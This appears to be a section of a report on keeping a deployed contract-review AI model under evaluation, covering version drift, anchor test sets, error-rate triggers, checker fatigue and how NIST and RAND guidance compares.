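| A rise in errors | Checks and complaints | Check every contract until someone finds the cause |

Only some of these events require new test results. For example, if the model's price rises from $1 to $15, the insurer can calculate, without more testing, that the checked model now needs a success rate above 70% to beat the person.

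*Version Drift* reports that Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names whenever a new release becomes available, while OpenAI and Anthropic also offer fixed versions. A company that uses a name whose underlying model can change may no longer be using the model it tested, and the switch is hard to notice because nothing in the company's own software has changed.

The best-known evidence dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks including mathematics, writing code and medical exam questions. *Version Drift* reports that they found substantial differences between the versions and called for continuous monitoring. They couldn't see inside OpenAI's systems, so they couldn't fully establish what had caused each change. Their results don't show that models generally get worse after release.

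More recent evidence shows that a service can change even when the model doesn't, so testing the same model version doesn't guarantee the same performance. Lambert reports in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that three bugs in vLLM, a program for running models, kept the Chinese model Kimi K2's success rate at using tools below 20%. After engineers fixed the bugs, the rate rose to 99.9%. The Network warns that commercial providers can also deliver a model in a degraded state, for instance after a configuration change. Neither source says how often this happens to paying customers.

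*Version Drift* recommends two sets of cases for detecting such changes. An anchor set stays the same, so a change in its results points to a change in the system. A challenge set adds new kinds of cases and recent failures, including near misses from an impossibility list. The insurer could run 50 anchor contracts every week for $50. If the model usually gets 46 right, a drop to 44 one week is probably chance, but a drop to 38 almost certainly has another cause.

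The number of errors the checkers catch gives a second warning. With 200 contracts a month, they should catch about 14 of the June model's errors. A month with 23 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the insurer could use 23 as its trigger. This warning mostly disappears once a model works alone, which makes the anchor set more important. If a person checks one contract in twenty and the model's success rate drops from 98.5% to 91%, the checker will take about six weeks on average to catch the first error.

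### When models arrive faster than test results

A company could object that new models come out faster than it can fully test them. Lambert notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, with benchmark scores too close to show which one to use. He also cites an estimate that running a modern set of agent tests thoroughly can cost more than $100,000.

The insurer's own test is much cheaper to repeat. Once people have written the answers, running 120 contracts through a new model costs $120 plus the time to score the results. The company can also screen each new model on 20 contracts first. A model that gets at least 16 right is good enough to use with a check, but only a model that makes at most one error goes on to the full test. The November model would reach the full test 96% of the time and the June model 45% of the time. If the full test allows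 no errors, the company can stop it at the first one, which for the June model would come at the eleventh contract on average.

The insurer can also skip releases. At 200 contracts a month, it can lose at most $3,800 a month by staying with the checked June model, and it would lose that much only if a perfect model were available for $1. If a release looks only slightly better, the insurer can reasonably wait for the next one.

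### Criteria that need review

The company can ask the same questions for years, but it has to update the numbers it uses to answer them. A change in the law may make a missed clause more expensive. New standard terms make some of the recorded answers wrong. The person's 97% may also fall if a model does most of the reviews and the staff get less practice, so the company should occasionally test people on the same contracts as the model.

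The list of options can also go out of date. Suppose a second model can check the first for $1 and catches 60% of its errors. A review then costs 2 + 200q dollars, which is $5 with the November model, compared with $8.50 for that model alone. The company would then have been wrong to assume that only a person could do the checking. Before relying on the 60% figure, it would need to measure the rate on its own contracts, because two models often make the same mistakes.

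The insurer could review all these numbers once a year, and immediately after a change in the law or in its standard terms. It should write down the reason for changing any number before it sees the next model's results.

### When people check less carefully

The calculation assumes that checkers catch 80% of errors whichever model they are checking, but they may catch a smaller share as errors become rarer. A checker finds something wrong in about one in fourteen of the June model's contracts but only about one in eighty-three of the November model's, and it is hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare. Even experienced people can miss a model's errors, as the consultants who trusted GPT-4's wrong analysis did.

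If the catch rate fell to 40%, a review by the checked June model would cost $38 instead of $20, and errors would remain in 5.4% of contracts. The success rate at which the model should work alone would also drop, from 97.5% to 95%, because a poor check is worth less. A manager could mistake this lower threshold for evidence that the model had become safer, when only the check had got worse.

A falling catch rate can also be mistaken for an improvement in the model. If the checkers report seven errors a month instead of fourteen, the model may be making fewer errors, or the checkers may be missing half of what they used to find. The insurer can find out which by planting errors, as in its pilot for disputed claims, as long as it removes any that the checkers miss before anyone signs. If the checkers catch 32 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 65% and 90%. The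 planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, since a checker may spot a wrong date but overlook a missing clause.

### How official guidance compares

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft in January 2026 that divides evaluation into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft follows much the same order as the insurer's procedure, but it concerns automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges can't meet every purpose.

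Researchers at Princeton University argued in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft should give reliability as much weight as accuracy. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. The newest models may have narrowed that gap, since GPT-6.2 Astra was highly consistent on *Humanity's First Exam*. The researchers also noted that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but not for working alone. In the contract example, a review at 90% accuracy costs $21 with a check and $51 without one.

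NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, is the closest match to the insurer's procedure. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights concludes that companies should care more about whether they learned what they needed to know from the evaluation than about whether a system has "passed TEVV".

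*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the best frequency for monitoring deployed systems as an open question. The insurer's weekly anchor set is therefore a reasonable choice given its costs and volume, but no official standard supports it. NIST is still adding to its guidance. In November it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

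The Network's guide explicitly leaves out how to interpret results. A company can follow it closely and carefully measure a score of 91%, but it will still need to know what errors and checks cost it to decide what to do with that score.

### Evaluation as a permanent job

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for continuing, funded evaluation of AI capabilities, independent of the leading developers. Evaluators would keep writing new tests, withhold some from developers and track how well models do real work. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if AI with very large effects arrives in the late 2020s.

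The proposal is mainly for governments and research funders, but an employer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a company disbands its project team after choosing a model, nobody will run the anchor set or notice that a result has expired. For the insurer's contracts, this work probably takes a few hours a week. One named person should be responsible for it and should be independent of the team that built the harness, because that team has a reason to hope for good results.

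Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. People can rarely specify the right threshold in advance, they disagree about what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. This is a serious objection to automatic rules in national policy, but a weaker one to such rules in contract reviews, where the company knows its costs fairly well and can reverse a decision within a day.

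The insurer can still take the warning into account by making the check easier to restore than to remove. If errors rise above the trigger, the insurer restores the check at once, without a meeting, because an unnecessary check costs only $10 per contract. If a new model passes the test for working alone, someone with authority over the contracts should first review its errors and anything that has changed since the company set the criteria. Waiting a month for that decision costs the insurer about $800.
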